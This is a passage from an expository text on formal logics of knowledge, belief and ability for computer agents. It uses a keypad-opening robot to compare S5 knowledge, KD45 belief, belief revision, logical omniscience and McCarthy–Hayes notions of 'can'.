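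Logicians call the resulting logic S5. Besides these four properties and ordinary propositional logic, it includes a rule that an agent knows whatever is true at every possible global state. The derivation uses no facts about robots or keypads. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that having the same local state is an equivalence relation on any set of global states.

Halpern and Moses pointed out an odd consequence of the rule about what is true everywhere: even a processor whose view never changes knows every fact that holds throughout the model. By this rule, a wooden doorstop in front of the keypad would know that the code is 1, 2 or 3.

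Davis and Morgenstern showed that stored sentences can satisfy the same axioms, but only under certain conditions. The truth axiom requires the designer to store only true sentences. Negative introspection requires a way to establish that a sentence does *not* follow from the stored ones. Propositional logic always has one in principle, but richer logics may not. Closure under consequence is an idealization, since even propositional reasoning can take a machine impractically long. Information-based knowledge avoids these difficulties because the machine does not have to work anything out.

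### The same robot with different runs

Adding the sticking sensor to the model changed what the robot knows after one try, but not what it knows at the start, because that sensor failed only after the bolt had slid back. We can add three more runs, one for each code, in which somebody has left the door open and the sensor was already stuck at "locked" when the robot arrived. Six global states then share the local state (locked, 0), and the door is open in three of them, so the robot no longer knows at the start that the door is locked.

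The robot also loses its later knowledge. In the new runs, it enters code after code at an open door and records each as a failure, so it reaches (locked, 2) whatever the code is. After two failures it therefore no longer knows that the code is 3, even though its program and memory are the same and, on this particular visit, the sensor may be working and the door locked.

Whether a program knows something therefore depends on which runs the model includes. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* calls what a local state encodes "system-dependent information". No logical rule determines whether to include runs in which sensors stick. If a designer includes every mishap she can imagine, her robot will know almost nothing about the world outside its memory. If she includes too few, she may conclude that the robot knows something that is actually false, because the axiom K *p* → *p* applies only to states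 in the model.

Probabilities might give a less strict test. Suppose the door starts locked, the codes are equally likely, and the sensor is stuck at "locked" on one visit in 100. If the robot tries one code and the sensor then reads "locked", the probability that the door is still locked is 200/201, or about 99.5 per cent. The robot does not know that the door is locked, because there is a possible state with the same memory and an open door, but most engineers would accept 99.5 per cent.

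Rosenschein and Kaelbling report that Rosenschein and Michal Irani developed a version of the theory along these lines and met a difficulty. In the strict version, information from different parts of a machine adds up. The reading "open" alone leaves all three codes possible, and a count of 1 alone leaves codes 2 and 3, but together they leave only code 2. A designer can therefore build the parts separately and rely on each part's information when she combines them. Probabilities do not combine this way. Given only a reading of "locked", the door is very probably locked. Given the same reading and a count of 3, it is certainly open, because one of the three codes must have worked and only a stuck sensor could have hidden it. Rosenschein and Irani therefore had the designer state probability bounds that stay reliable as more information comes in.

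### Alice and Bob

The choice of runs can change which facts an agent knows. Fagin and colleagues showed that it can also rule out some combinations of knowledge and ignorance that S5 allows.

Their example comes from earlier work by Fagin and Vardi. Two robots, Alice and Bob, observe their surroundings and then exchange messages. They never forget anything, their messages are honest, and each message either arrives within one round or does not arrive at all. The only fact about the surroundings that matters is *p*, say that it is raining in San Francisco. Consider this state of knowledge, with K_A for what Alice knows and K_B for what Bob knows:

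not K_A *p*, and not K_A not *p*, and K_A((*p* and K_B *p*) or (not *p* and not K_B not *p*))

Alice does not know whether it is raining, but she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob does not know it. This situation is consistent with every axiom of S5 and is not obviously strange.

Nevertheless, Alice can never get into this state. Suppose it is dry. Then neither robot knows that it is dry. Bob could honestly tell Alice "I don't know that it is raining", and she would conclude that it is dry, because if it were raining he would know. They would then have learned about the weather just by talking, although neither knew anything about it beforehand, which is impossible. So it must be raining. The same argument works in every situation in which Alice has the same information, so she knows it is raining, which contradicts our assumption that she does not.

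The state is reachable under slightly different assumptions, even though the argument against it seems conclusive. Let *p* be "the communication line between Alice and Bob is up", and suppose that *p* is true and Alice has sent the message "Hello".

| Situation | Alice's local state | Bob's local state |
|---|---|---|
| Line up, Alice sends "Hello" | Sent | Received |
| Line down, Alice sends "Hello" | Sent | Nothing received |
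| Line up, Alice sends nothing | Nothing sent | Nothing received |

Alice cannot tell whether her message got through. If the line is up, Bob has the message and knows that the line is up. If it is down, Bob has received nothing, but he does not know that the line is down, because Alice might not have written. This combination is the supposedly unreachable state. The impossibility argument fails because it relied on a message from Bob that a dead line would not carry.

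The argument still fails if Bob has a separate, completely reliable line back to Alice. Let *p* now be "the line from Alice to Bob is up". The table stays the same, and Bob can now always reply, but the premise that the robots cannot learn by talking what neither of them knew before is false. When "Hello" arrives, Bob learns that the line is up, which neither robot knew before.

Forgetting also makes the state reachable, even if *p* is about the weather again. Suppose Alice knows that Bob never forgets that it is raining but may forget that it is dry. It is raining, and Bob knows it. He tells her "I know whether it is raining", and then "I don't know that it is dry". If Alice knew that Bob had a perfect memory, she could conclude that it is raining. But for all she knows, it is dry and Bob forgot this between the two messages. So she still does not know whether it is raining, and she is back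 in the "unreachable" state. Fagin and colleagues admit that the story is a little contrived, but forgetting is ordinary. A machine that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory, so a machine with finitely many states is the standard example of one that forgets.

The stories illustrate a theorem with three conditions: the agents never forget, the surroundings do not affect how the system moves from one state to the next, and the agents' initial observations are independent of one another. The last condition excludes, for example, a system in which exactly one of two sensors can make a certain observation. When all three conditions hold, S5 is incomplete and needs a further axiom, which says that if the agents' pooled information rules out some state of the surroundings, at least one agent can rule it out alone. The Alice and Bob state violates this axiom. If it is dry, their pooled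 information rules out rain, because Alice knows that Bob would know if it were raining, and Bob does not know that it is. Yet neither can rule out rain alone. Without any one of the three conditions, the extra axiom is no longer required, and every state of knowledge that S5 allows can occur in some system.

The result assumes that the surroundings stay fixed throughout a run. The keypad's code stays fixed but the bolt can move, so the result does not carry over directly to the robot at the door. The robot would also fail one of the conditions, because the code affects whether the next reading is "open", which is how the robot learns the code by trying. A designer still cannot tell from S5 alone what her agents can come to know. She also has to examine her assumptions about memory, communication and the surroundings.

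### Knowledge that the program cannot report

Under all of these definitions, a program can know something without having any access to that knowledge, so Fagin and colleagues call such knowledge external. Halpern and Moses emphasize that they ascribe knowledge to a processor even if it is not "aware" of that knowledge and does no computation to obtain it.

After two failures, the keypad robot knows that the code is 3, but it has no routine for answering if somebody asks for the code. The designer can add one by working out from the table that the robot knows the code is 3 exactly when its count is 2, and writing an instruction to display "3" at that count. She reasons about the possible states once, before the robot runs, and the robot only has to compare its count with 2. Rex, a language that Rosenschein and Kaelbling introduced in 1986, lets designers build machines whose informational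 properties they can prove in this way.

A requirement that a program know something does not ensure that the program can report it. "After two failures the robot shall know the code" is true of the original robot with a sound sensor, even though that robot cannot tell the client the code. If the client wants the code shown on a display, the requirement has to include the display.

### Is this knowledge or only information?

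A natural objection is that merely carrying information does not amount to knowledge. Under this definition, even a doorstop knows the range of possible codes. Philosophers have long complained that S5 describes perfect reasoners, which people are not. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* calls the definition powerful for analysing systems but finds several of its basic properties problematic for modelling the human operators.

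Fagin and colleagues reply that the disputed axioms are controversial for some notions of knowledge but not for theirs. This is fair, but it concedes a good deal to the objector, because it means the philosophers were discussing a different notion. Rosenschein and Kaelbling often say instead that a memory location has "information", and a designer who prefers that word could use it throughout and keep all the theorems.

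The better argument for saying "knows" comes from network protocols, which Shoham took as his successful example. Halpern and Moses quote a typical remark by protocol designers: once the sender receives the acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver has the current packet, so it can safely discard the packet and send the next one. Published correctness proofs traditionally left out such remarks and used combinatorial arguments that were hard to follow. With the information-based definition, the remark can go into the proof, where it means that in every possible run, whenever the sender's memory is in the state that follows an acknowledgement, the packet has arrived.

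A designer can also use the definition to find mistakes. Suppose that all acknowledgements are identical and the line sometimes loses or delays messages. The sender sends packet 1, gets no reply in time, and sends it again. The receiver gets both copies and acknowledges both. After the first acknowledgement, the sender moves on to packet 2, which the line loses. Then the delayed second acknowledgement arrives, leaving the sender's memory as it would be if packet 2 had got through. So the sender does not know that packet 2 has arrived, and if it discards the packet, the data are lost. The alternating bit protocol prevents this by labelling successive packets 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and repeating the label in the acknowledgement. The late acknowledgement then carries a 0 while the sender is waiting for a 1, so the sender can tell the two situations apart as long as the line keeps messages in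 order.

Halpern and Zuck (1987), in *A little knowledge goes a long way*, used this kind of reasoning to derive a family of protocols for transmitting a sequence of data. The alternating bit protocol, Stenning's protocol and those of Aho, Ullman and Yannakakis are all instances of a single protocol stated in terms of knowledge. Halpern and Zuck say the derivation gives correctness proofs for all of them that are uniform and, in their view, easy. Covering several published protocols with one derivation is a solid result, and it makes it difficult to dismiss knowledge as a mere label.

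The definition ignores how well a machine can reason, which is useful for proving that a task is impossible. Halpern and Moses use the complete history as the view in such proofs, because a processor that lacks the necessary knowledge even with that view cannot perform the task. If the keypad allowed only one try, no program could guarantee opening the door. All three codes are compatible with everything the robot has observed at the start, so better reasoning would not identify the right one.

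Showing that a fact follows from a machine's memory doesn't prove that the machine *can* act on it, because the fact may be far too hard for the machine to work out. Halpern and Moses accept that when knowledge is meant to match what processors can do, its definition often has to take their computing power into account. The sender in the alternating bit protocol doesn't need this refinement, because it only has to compare two bits.

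## When does a program believe something?

If an agent has information-based knowledge that a door is locked, then the door is locked, because K *p* → *p* holds throughout the system model. A definition of belief must instead allow the agent to be wrong.

Suppose the keypad robot has a belief base. It reads the sensor on the bolt, stores "the door is locked" and drives to a charger at the other end of the building, where it can't read the sensor. While it is there, someone opens the door. The sentence stays in the belief base, and the program will rely on it until a new reading replaces it.

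The table compares three situations. In all of them, the sensor's reports are always true, and the system model includes runs in which someone opens the door while the robot is away.

| Situation | Is the stored sentence true? | Knowledge as true belief | Information-based knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at the door, door locked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot at the charger, door still locked | Yes | Yes | No |
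| Robot at the charger, door open | No | No | No |

The robot stores the sentence in all three situations, so on the stored reading it always believes that the door is locked. The two accounts of knowledge give different results for the middle row. *Formal Methods in DAI* reports that researchers usually define knowledge as true belief, and on that definition the robot at the charger knows that the door is locked as long as nobody has touched the door. On the information-based definition the robot doesn't know this, because its memory would be the same if somebody had touched the door. Klassen (2021), in *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, notes that philosophers have debated whether knowledge also needs something like a justification, while many works in logic require only that what an agent knows be true.

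### Four definitions of belief

*Technical Framework*, a chapter on the logic of multiagent systems, describes two main kinds of definition in the literature. Under a sentential definition, an agent's beliefs are the sentences in its store. Under a possible-worlds definition, they are whatever is true in every world the agent considers possible. Sentential definitions differ in how much reasoning from the stored sentences they count towards belief, which makes four definitions in all.

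Let Δ be the set of sentences in the belief base. After two failed tries, Δ contains "the code is 1, 2 or 3", "the code is not 1" and "the code is not 2".

| Definition | B *p* is true if and only if | Does the robot believe that the code is 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | *p* ∈ Δ (*p* is one of the stored sentences) | No |
| Classical consequence | Δ ⊨ *p* (*p* is true in every case in which all of Δ is true) | Yes |
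| The program's rules | Δ ⊢ρ *p* (the program's own rules, ρ, lead from Δ to *p*) | It depends on ρ |
| Possible states | *p* is true at every state that the robot treats as possible | Yes, if those are the states that fit Δ |

The storage definition, *p* ∈ Δ, is the easiest to check because it only requires looking up a sentence. But it makes belief depend on wording. Under this definition, a robot that stores "the door is locked and the light is off" does not believe that the door is locked unless it also stores that sentence separately. *Technical Framework* adds that sentential definitions involve no model of the world, so they give the stored sentences no meaning. For example, the storage definition does not connect the string "the door is locked" to the state of any door.

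*A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) defines a program's beliefs as the sentences it can derive from its belief base using its own rules, which may be incomplete. Suppose a robot's belief base contains "1, 2 or 3", "not 1" and "not 2", and its only rule is to remove a denied alternative from a list. It derives "2 or 3" from the first two sentences, then "3" from that result and "not 2". If its only rule were to derive *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", it would derive nothing, because the belief base contains no "if" sentence. Two robots with identical belief bases but different rules can therefore have different beliefs.

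Konolige's definition gives the same answers as storage when the program has no inference rules, and the same answers as classical consequence when its rules can derive every logical consequence. Rules of intermediate strength give answers between the two. Hardly any general law about belief holds for all choices of the rules ρ, so an analyst has to learn a particular program's rules before she can conclude much.

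### Possible states and the logic KD45

The possible-states definition uses a relation R between global states, where R(*s*, *t*) means that at *s* the robot treats *t* as possible:

B *p* is true at *s* if and only if *p* is true at every state *t* such that R(*s*, *t*).

Information-based knowledge is defined in the same way, with sameness of local state as the relation. Every state has the same local state as itself, so knowledge is always true. For belief, the designer drops the requirement that R link each state to itself. Suppose the robot is at the charger, and let *u* be the state in which the door is open and *v* the state in which the door is locked. In both states, the robot treats only *v* as possible, so at *u* it falsely believes that the door is locked.

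Designers usually impose three conditions on R, each of which makes an axiom true:

- R is serial, meaning that the agent treats at least one state as possible. This gives axiom D, B *p* → not B not *p*: the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation.
- R is transitive, meaning that R(*s*, *u*) holds whenever R(*s*, *t*) and R(*t*, *u*) do. This gives axiom 4, B *p* → B B *p*: the agent believes that it has the beliefs it has.
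- R is Euclidean, meaning that R(*t*, *u*) holds whenever R(*s*, *t*) and R(*s*, *u*) do. This gives axiom 5, not B *p* → B not B *p*: if the agent lacks a belief, it believes that it lacks it.

Axiom K, which is closure under consequence, holds for any R. Together with K, these axioms make up the logic KD45. The relation for the robot at the charger satisfies all three conditions, since its only links are from *u* to *v* and from *v* to itself.

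Under KD45, the robot believes that each of its current beliefs is true, even if it has been wrong about the door on half its visits. Designers may not expect this, but it follows from the Euclidean condition. If the robot treats *t* as possible at *s*, applying the condition with *t* in both places gives R(*t*, *t*). So if the robot believes *p* at *t*, then *p* is true at *t*. This holds at every state the robot treats as possible at *s*, so at *s* it believes "if I believe *p*, then *p* is true".

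The robot at the charger can therefore report what it believes but not which of its beliefs are knowledge. Davis and Morgenstern give the example of someone who firmly believes that the world is flat. His belief is false, so it isn't knowledge, but he has no way to find that out. If a designer defines knowledge as whatever follows from the true sentences in the belief base, negative introspection fails for knowledge as soon as one stored sentence is false, though it can still hold for belief. *Formal Methods in DAI* calls negative introspection for belief a particularly strong assumption for agents with limited powers of reasoning.

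A harder question is where the accessibility relation R comes from. Davis and Morgenstern admit that the possible-worlds definition can seem circular, because a world is possible for an agent if it is consistent with what the agent knows, and the agent knows whatever is true in all its possible worlds. They conclude that the definition provides a model for reasoning about the axioms but no way to determine what anybody in an actual situation knows.

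A belief base can avoid the circularity. *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, by Lorini and Romero, uses logics in which an agent's explicit beliefs are the facts in its belief base and its implicit beliefs are the facts deducible from the base. The designer can then let R link each state to exactly those states where every sentence in the base is true. For sentences about doors and codes, the possible-states definition then counts the agent as believing exactly what follows from the base in classical logic, and R depends on the base, which an engineer can inspect.

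### How a false belief gives way

Suppose the robot now enters 3 and the sensor still reads "locked". The program treats this as another failure and adds "the code is not 3" to the belief base, which is now inconsistent. Under the storage definition, this changes little. The robot has four beliefs, none of which is the direct negation of another. Under classical consequence, the robot now believes every sentence, because no case makes all four beliefs true and so every sentence follows from them. It believes that the door is locked, that it is open, and that the code is 17. If R links only to states that fit the belief base, it now links to none, so R is no longer serial and the robot's beliefs no longer satisfy KD45.

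Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known account of how to repair such a set of beliefs in 1985, as a set of postulates for rational revision. As Klassen summarizes them, the revised beliefs must include the new information and must be consistent unless the new information contradicts itself. If the new information was compatible with the old beliefs, all of the old beliefs must stay. The postulates allow more than one way of revising, so they do not determine whether the robot should give up "not 1", "not 2" or "1, 2 or 3".

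One way to define belief is to rank states by plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible states that its observations have not ruled out. When an observation eliminates all of those states, the agent relies on the next most plausible ones. Klassen ranks situations by counting the abnormalities in each. For the robot, suppose that only a sensor stuck at "locked" counts as an abnormality and that the door was locked at the start.

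| Observations | Most plausible states left | What the robot believes |
|---|---|---|
| "Locked" at the start | Sensor works; code 1, 2 or 3 | The door is locked |
| "Locked" after trying 1 and 2 | Sensor works; code 3 | The door is locked; the code is 3 |
| "Locked" after trying 1, 2 and 3 | Sensor stuck; code 1, 2 or 3 | The door is open; the sensor is stuck |

After the third try, the readings fit only states in which the sensor is stuck. The robot stops believing that the code is 3, but does not conclude that the code is *not* 3. That conclusion was only as reliable as the sensor, so the program should have revised its beliefs using the reading itself.

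The ranking also handles the robot's return from the charger. A sensor reading of "open" rules out the states in which nobody touched the door. The robot then comes to believe that somebody opened it, provided the designer included states in which that happened and gave them a lower rank. Klassen argues that plausibility means designers don't have to get an agent's beliefs exactly right. They still have to think of the alternatives, because the robot can only come to believe in states that are in the model.

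Most of this theory assumes that an agent's beliefs already include all their logical consequences. According to *Formalizing a Deductively Open Belief Space*, this is computationally hard or impossible to implement, so it is difficult to judge working systems by the theory's postulates. The paper therefore adapts the postulates to a system that starts from a base set of hypotheses and has not drawn every conclusion from them.

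### Belief as high probability

A designer who has probabilities can define belief by a threshold θ:

B *p* is true if and only if P(*p*) ≥ θ.

*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel et al., 2025) models how people describe other agents' beliefs. In the model, "the player believes *p*" means that the player assigns *p* a probability above some threshold, and "the player knows *p*" means that the player believes *p* and *p* is true.

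Threshold belief is not closed under conjunction. Before the robot's first try, each of the three codes is equally likely to be right. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot believes "the code is not 1", "the code is not 2" and "the code is not 3", because each has probability 2/3. But it does not believe "the code is neither 1 nor 2", which has probability 1/3. The robot therefore believes of each code that it is wrong, while being certain that one of them is right.

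As Klassen points out, the problem persists for any threshold below 1. A higher threshold just takes a larger lottery to produce it. With *n* equally likely codes, "the code is not 1" has probability 1 − 1/*n*, which reaches 0.99 when *n* is 100 and 0.9999 on a keypad with 10,000 four-digit codes. A threshold of exactly 1 restores closure, but a robot whose sensor might be stuck would then believe very little about the door. The robot also could not correct its mistakes, because updating on evidence in the usual way never lowers a probability of 1.

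The failure appears in the worked case as well. Suppose, as before, that the sensor is stuck at "locked" on one visit in 100 and the door starts locked. After the robot has tried 1 and 2 and the sensor still reads "locked", the probabilities are these:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| The code is 1, 2 or 3 | 1 |
| The code is not 1 | 101/102, about 99.02 per cent |
| The code is not 2 | 101/102, about 99.02 per cent |
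| The code is 3 | 100/102, about 98.04 per cent |

With a threshold of 0.99, the robot believes all three premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. With a threshold of 0.95, it believes the conclusion too.

It is debatable whether this is a defect. In Makinson's paradox of the preface, an author believes every sentence in her book and also believes that the book contains errors. That seems reasonable, yet her beliefs cannot all be true, and a KD45 agent could not hold them together. Under a threshold definition of belief, she can. A robot's planner can go wrong, however, if it treats each belief as certain. Ten independent beliefs, each with a probability of 99 per cent, have only about a 90 per cent chance of all being true, so a plan that depends on all ten needs its own probability calculation.

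People also choose which belief to ascribe more by how well it explains an agent's actions than by how likely the ascription is to be true. Ying and colleagues showed 41 participants animations of a player searching boxes for keys, and asked them to rank three statements about the player's beliefs by how natural each was as a description. The average rankings correlated at 0.36 with a model that used only the probability that each statement was true, and at 0.81 with a model that used only how far the belief explained the player's actions. All the statements were plausible by design, so the participants were not choosing explanation over truth. But the result fits the engineer's remark that the robot believes the code is 3, because she picks, from everything she could say about its beliefs, the one that explains which key it will press next.

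### Logical omniscience

An agent is logically omniscient if its beliefs are closed under logical consequence. The possible-states definition makes every agent logically omniscient, because whatever follows from sentences true at all the possible states is also true at all of them. Information-based knowledge is closed for the same reason. The agent therefore believes every theorem of logic and mathematics. Defining belief by classical consequence has the same effect more directly.

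The threshold definition solves only part of the problem. An agent can now believe several premises without believing a conclusion that follows from them together. But if *q* follows from *p* alone, then *q* is at least as probable as *p*, so an agent that believes *p* also believes *q*. The agent also believes every theorem, because theorems have probability 1.

Real programs cannot meet this standard. To check by brute force whether a conclusion follows from a belief base about 30 independent yes-or-no facts, a program must try more than a billion combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. Davis and Morgenstern note that the problem is co-NP-complete, which means no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

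Sometimes the exaggeration does no harm. Shoham gave simple network protocols as an example, and Davis and Morgenstern describe one in detail. The nodes of a network must arrange themselves into a tree in which each node knows which neighbour is its parent. Node E has neighbours D, M and N. It knows that it has at most one parent, and that of any two neighbours one is the parent of the other. When D reports that it is E's parent, E infers that it is itself the parent of M and N, and tells them so. In their example, the information spreads from the root to every node within three time steps. An omniscient E would believe infinitely many other things, but the protocol uses only these short inferences, which a few lines of code can perform. The proof that the protocol works therefore applies to the real nodes.

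Logical omniscience matters in cryptography, Shoham's contrasting case, because an omniscient eavesdropper who knows the product of two primes also knows the primes. This is realistic for 3233, whose factors, 53 and 61, are easy to find. But the definition also implies that the eavesdropper knows the factors of a 600-digit product, which no known method could factor on ordinary computers in any useful time. If a private key depends on such factors, the requirement "no eavesdropper knows the private key" is therefore false of every system, however secure. According to Davis and Morgenstern, the real requirement is that nobody should be able to compute the private key from the public one without inordinate computing resources. A logic of omniscient agents can't express this requirement because it has no way to represent computational effort.

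One response is to reinterpret the operator as marking what follows from an agent's knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself. Hintikka mentioned this reading of his operator but did not favour it. The other remedies add a second, narrower kind of belief.

### Explicit belief, awareness and algorithms

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, used separate operators for implicit and explicit belief. An agent's implicit beliefs include all the consequences of its explicit ones, and its explicit beliefs can be few. To keep them few, he evaluated explicit belief at situations, which, unlike possible worlds, can be incomplete or incoherent. In an incomplete situation, "the battery is low" may be neither true nor false. "The battery is low or not low" is then not true, so an agent can fail to believe this trivial truth. In an incoherent situation, a sentence can be both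 true and false.

Incoherent situations block the inference that the code is 3. In one such situation, "the code is 1" is both true and false, "the code is 2" is false and "the code is 3" is not true. "The code is 1, 2 or 3" is true there because "the code is 1" is true, and "not 1" and "not 2" are also true. All three stored sentences are then true, although "the code is 3" is not. So the robot need not explicitly believe that the code is 3, even though it believes so implicitly.

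Levesque argued that his logic is also more viable computationally, but its explicit beliefs are still closed under some inferences. An agent that explicitly believes "*p* and *q*" also explicitly believes *p*, whether or not its program ever splits the conjunction. The survey page *Levesque* lists this unrealistic result as one of four objections. The others are that the original logic had no quantifiers ("all", "some"), that it did not seem to allow beliefs about beliefs, and that situations are even more mysterious than possible worlds.

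Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern responded with several logics in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*. One extends Levesque's to many agents and to beliefs about beliefs. Another adds to each state *s* a set A(*s*) of sentences of which the agent is aware:

The agent explicitly believes *p* at *s* if and only if B *p* is true at *s* and *p* ∈ A(*s*).

The robot explicitly believes "the code is 3" if and only if that sentence is in the awareness set A(*s*). The designer can put any sentences in this set, for example all those below a certain length. This flexibility is also the weakness of the approach, because the set may contain "*p* and *q*" but not "*q* and *p*", and nothing in the logic explains why a given sentence is in it.

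Awareness in the everyday sense does not solve the cryptographic problem. An eavesdropper may well consider the hypothesis that a certain pair of primes are the factors, which makes her aware of that sentence. If it is true, she also implicitly believes it, and so by definition she explicitly believes it, although she has not done the multiplication. To avoid this, the designer would have to put into A(*s*) only what the eavesdropper can work out, which the definition itself should have specified. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, also finds critical problems in treating explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness, and proposes a different semantics.

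Fagin and Halpern's logic of local reasoning deals with another source of the problem. An agent may keep its beliefs in separate compartments and never combine them. The robot's route planner might assume that the door is open while its keypad routine assumes that it is locked. In this logic the robot believes both, since each is a belief in some compartment, but it does not believe the contradiction. Its beliefs are therefore not closed under conjunction, as with the lottery. According to a review, the journal version, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), stresses that logical omniscience has several sources, which is a good reason not to expect one remedy to work for all of them.

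Algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern and others proposed in 1994, includes computation in the definition of knowledge. The agent's local state includes a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent algorithmically knows *p* if the procedure returns "yes" for *p*. If the eavesdropper's procedure tries every divisor up to a million and then stops, she knows the factors of 3233 but not those of a product of two 300-digit primes, which is the distinction the cryptographer needs.

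Kaplan and Schubert (2000) apply a similar idea to belief. In their logic, a finite computation produces any beliefs that an agent has not explicitly learned, and the analyst can choose the mechanism that performs it. Suppose the robot's mechanism can eliminate one alternative per question and keeps no record of the result. When asked whether the code is 3, the robot narrows the alternatives to "2 or 3" and does not answer yes. With a mechanism that allows two steps per question, it would answer yes. If the mechanism meets certain conditions, one agent can soundly infer what another agent with the same mechanism believes by running its own mechanism on the other's information.

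These definitions do not guarantee general laws of knowledge or belief. An algorithm can be unsound and answer "yes" to a falsehood, in which case its answer should not be called knowledge. It can also answer "yes" to *p* and "don't know" to a trivial rewording of *p*. For a security engineer, analysing one algorithm is not enough, because she does not know which one the eavesdropper will run. She has to show that every algorithm the eavesdropper has the resources to run will fail, which requires computational complexity theory as well as a logic of belief.

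### Choosing by the inferences an application needs

*Formal Methods in DAI* suggests why the omniscient definitions remain in use despite these problems. Sentential approaches avoid omniscience, but they do not naturally support inferences that connect belief with intention and other attitudes, so researchers have paid them less attention. The choice between the two depends on which inferences the designer needs.

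If the program acts only on sentences that it looks up, storage is enough, but the designer must make sure the program stores every conclusion it needs. The keypad robot, for example, needs an instruction to store "the code is 3" once the other two codes have failed. If the robot has to answer a caller within a second, the designer needs Konolige's rules or a mechanism with a limit on its steps. If it has to recover when the door does something it didn't expect, she needs a ranking of states by plausibility. If it has to weigh the cost of acting on a false belief, she needs the probabilities themselves, because a threshold would discard information she could use.

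If the robot's rules are sound, a designer can safely use an omniscient definition to show that the robot will not reach a conclusion, as in the impossibility proofs about knowledge, but not to show that it will reach one. After two failures, "the code is 3" follows from the belief base, but to justify predicting that the robot will enter 3, the designer has to check that its rules include the elimination of alternatives.

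## When is a program able to do something?

Suppose the code is 3. The keypad robot's program enters the codes in ascending order, so the robot starts with 1, but it seems right to say that it could have opened the door at once by entering 3. Claims about ability concern moves that an agent may never make, and definitions of ability differ mainly in which of those moves they count as available.

According to the conditional account, a long-standing proposal in philosophy, an agent can do something if and only if it would do it if it decided to. Shoham mentioned this proposal before leaving his own capability operator undefined. The account works well in simple cases. The robot can press the 3 key, because a command to press 3 would move its arm to that key. It can't lift the door off its hinges, because no command would have that effect.

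The standard objection is that an agent may be unable to make the decision. In an example that the philosopher Keith Lehrer published in 1968, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one from a bowl if he chose to, so on the conditional account he can. But his aversion prevents him from choosing to, so it seems that he can't. Similarly, a safety rule might stop the robot from adopting the goal of opening a door while the fire alarm is ringing, even though it would open the door if it adopted that goal. A defender of the account could require that the agent also be able to make the decision, but that makes the definition of "can" circular. If we apply the account again to define this second ability, we learn only that the agent would decide if it decided to decide.

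J. L. Austin had raised a different problem in 1956. A good golfer misses a very short putt that he could have holed. He decided to hole it and tried, so the conditional was false on that occasion, but he still had the ability. With software, it is also hard to find the decision in the code. The keypad program enters 3 first only if somebody sets its count to 2, and setting a counter is hardly a decision by the robot.

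### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, defined "can" without mentioning decisions. They described the world as a set of connected automata, simple machines that move from state to state in discrete steps. Each automaton's next state depends on its present state and on the signals it receives from the others. To find out what automaton *p* can do, the analyst imagines disconnecting its output lines and feeding arbitrary signals into them. In a given situation, *p* can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually make the condition true, whether or not *p* would actually send those signals.

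In their example, three automata start in state 0. At each step, automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3. Automaton 1 sends 2 at the first step and 1 from then on, and automaton 3 always sends 0. Automaton 2 therefore goes from 0 to 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1. But automaton 1 *can* put it in state 1, because sending 1 at the first step would do so. Automaton 3 can't, because automaton 2 would still receive the 2 from automaton 1.

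McCarthy and Hayes considered this notion roughly right for a program that chooses its actions by reasoning. Until the program finishes reasoning, it hasn't computed what it will do, so it can treat several outputs as possible even though it is deterministic.

The answer depends on where the analyst makes the cut. If she cuts at a person's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry him over it. If she cuts where nerve signals reach the muscles, he cannot do that, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned, because suitable nerve signals would keep him upright. If she could cut at an "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain, he could not dial the President's secret telephone number, because the rest of his brain does not contain it. McCarthy and Hayes advised against looking for a single best notion of ability,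 since people use several. Their advice makes sense for the robot with the safety rule, which can open the door during a fire alarm if the cut is between the program and the arm, but not if the cut is before the safety rule. An electrician testing the arm and a fire officer would reasonably choose different cuts.

If signals also arrive from outside the system, "can" has two further meanings. It can mean that one fixed sequence of outputs achieves the goal whatever signals arrive, or that the automaton achieves the goal by choosing its outputs based on the signals it receives. Suppose a wrong code locks the door again, and the goal is for the door to be open after three steps. No fixed sequence of entries works for all three codes, because the last entry has to be the right one. But a robot that responds to its sensor can try the codes in order and stop when the door opens.

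With a cut between program and arm, the keypad robot can open the door at the first try, whatever the code is. This is the reading on which some code works. McCarthy and Hayes also listed stronger senses in which a program "can" achieve something:

- A subprogram exists that would achieve it if it were in memory and running, whether or not the program has any information about this subprogram.
- Such a subprogram exists, and the information in memory implies that it would work, by a proof that the program is capable of checking.
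- The program's usual problem-solving procedure will find such a subprogram if it takes on the goal.

The original keypad robot can open the door on the first try only in the weakest of these senses. If the code is 3, the one-line program "enter 3" would open it, but nothing in the robot's memory at the start implies that this program would work.

### Knowing which action to take

Opening a safe with a key requires having the key, but McCarthy and Hayes observed that a combination lock requires no such object. Anyone who dials 34125 on a safe with that combination will open it, though most people don't know that 34125 is the number to dial. To express this, they introduced a function for a person's *idea* of the combination. A person can always dial their idea of the combination, and the safe opens if the idea is correct. But a telephone number needs another such function, and they admitted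 that this was ad hoc.

Moore used a logic of knowledge instead. According to *Know-How*, a chapter on agents' abilities, his definition requires an agent to know that a plan will achieve the goal and to be able to identify each action in it. Identifying an action means knowing it under a rigid designator, a name that picks out the same action in every possible situation. "Enter 3" is such a name, but "enter the right code" is not, because it stands for different key presses in different situations. At the start, only the weaker of these two statements is true of the robot:

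K(there is an action *a* such that doing *a* opens the door)

there is an action *a* such that K(doing *a* opens the door)

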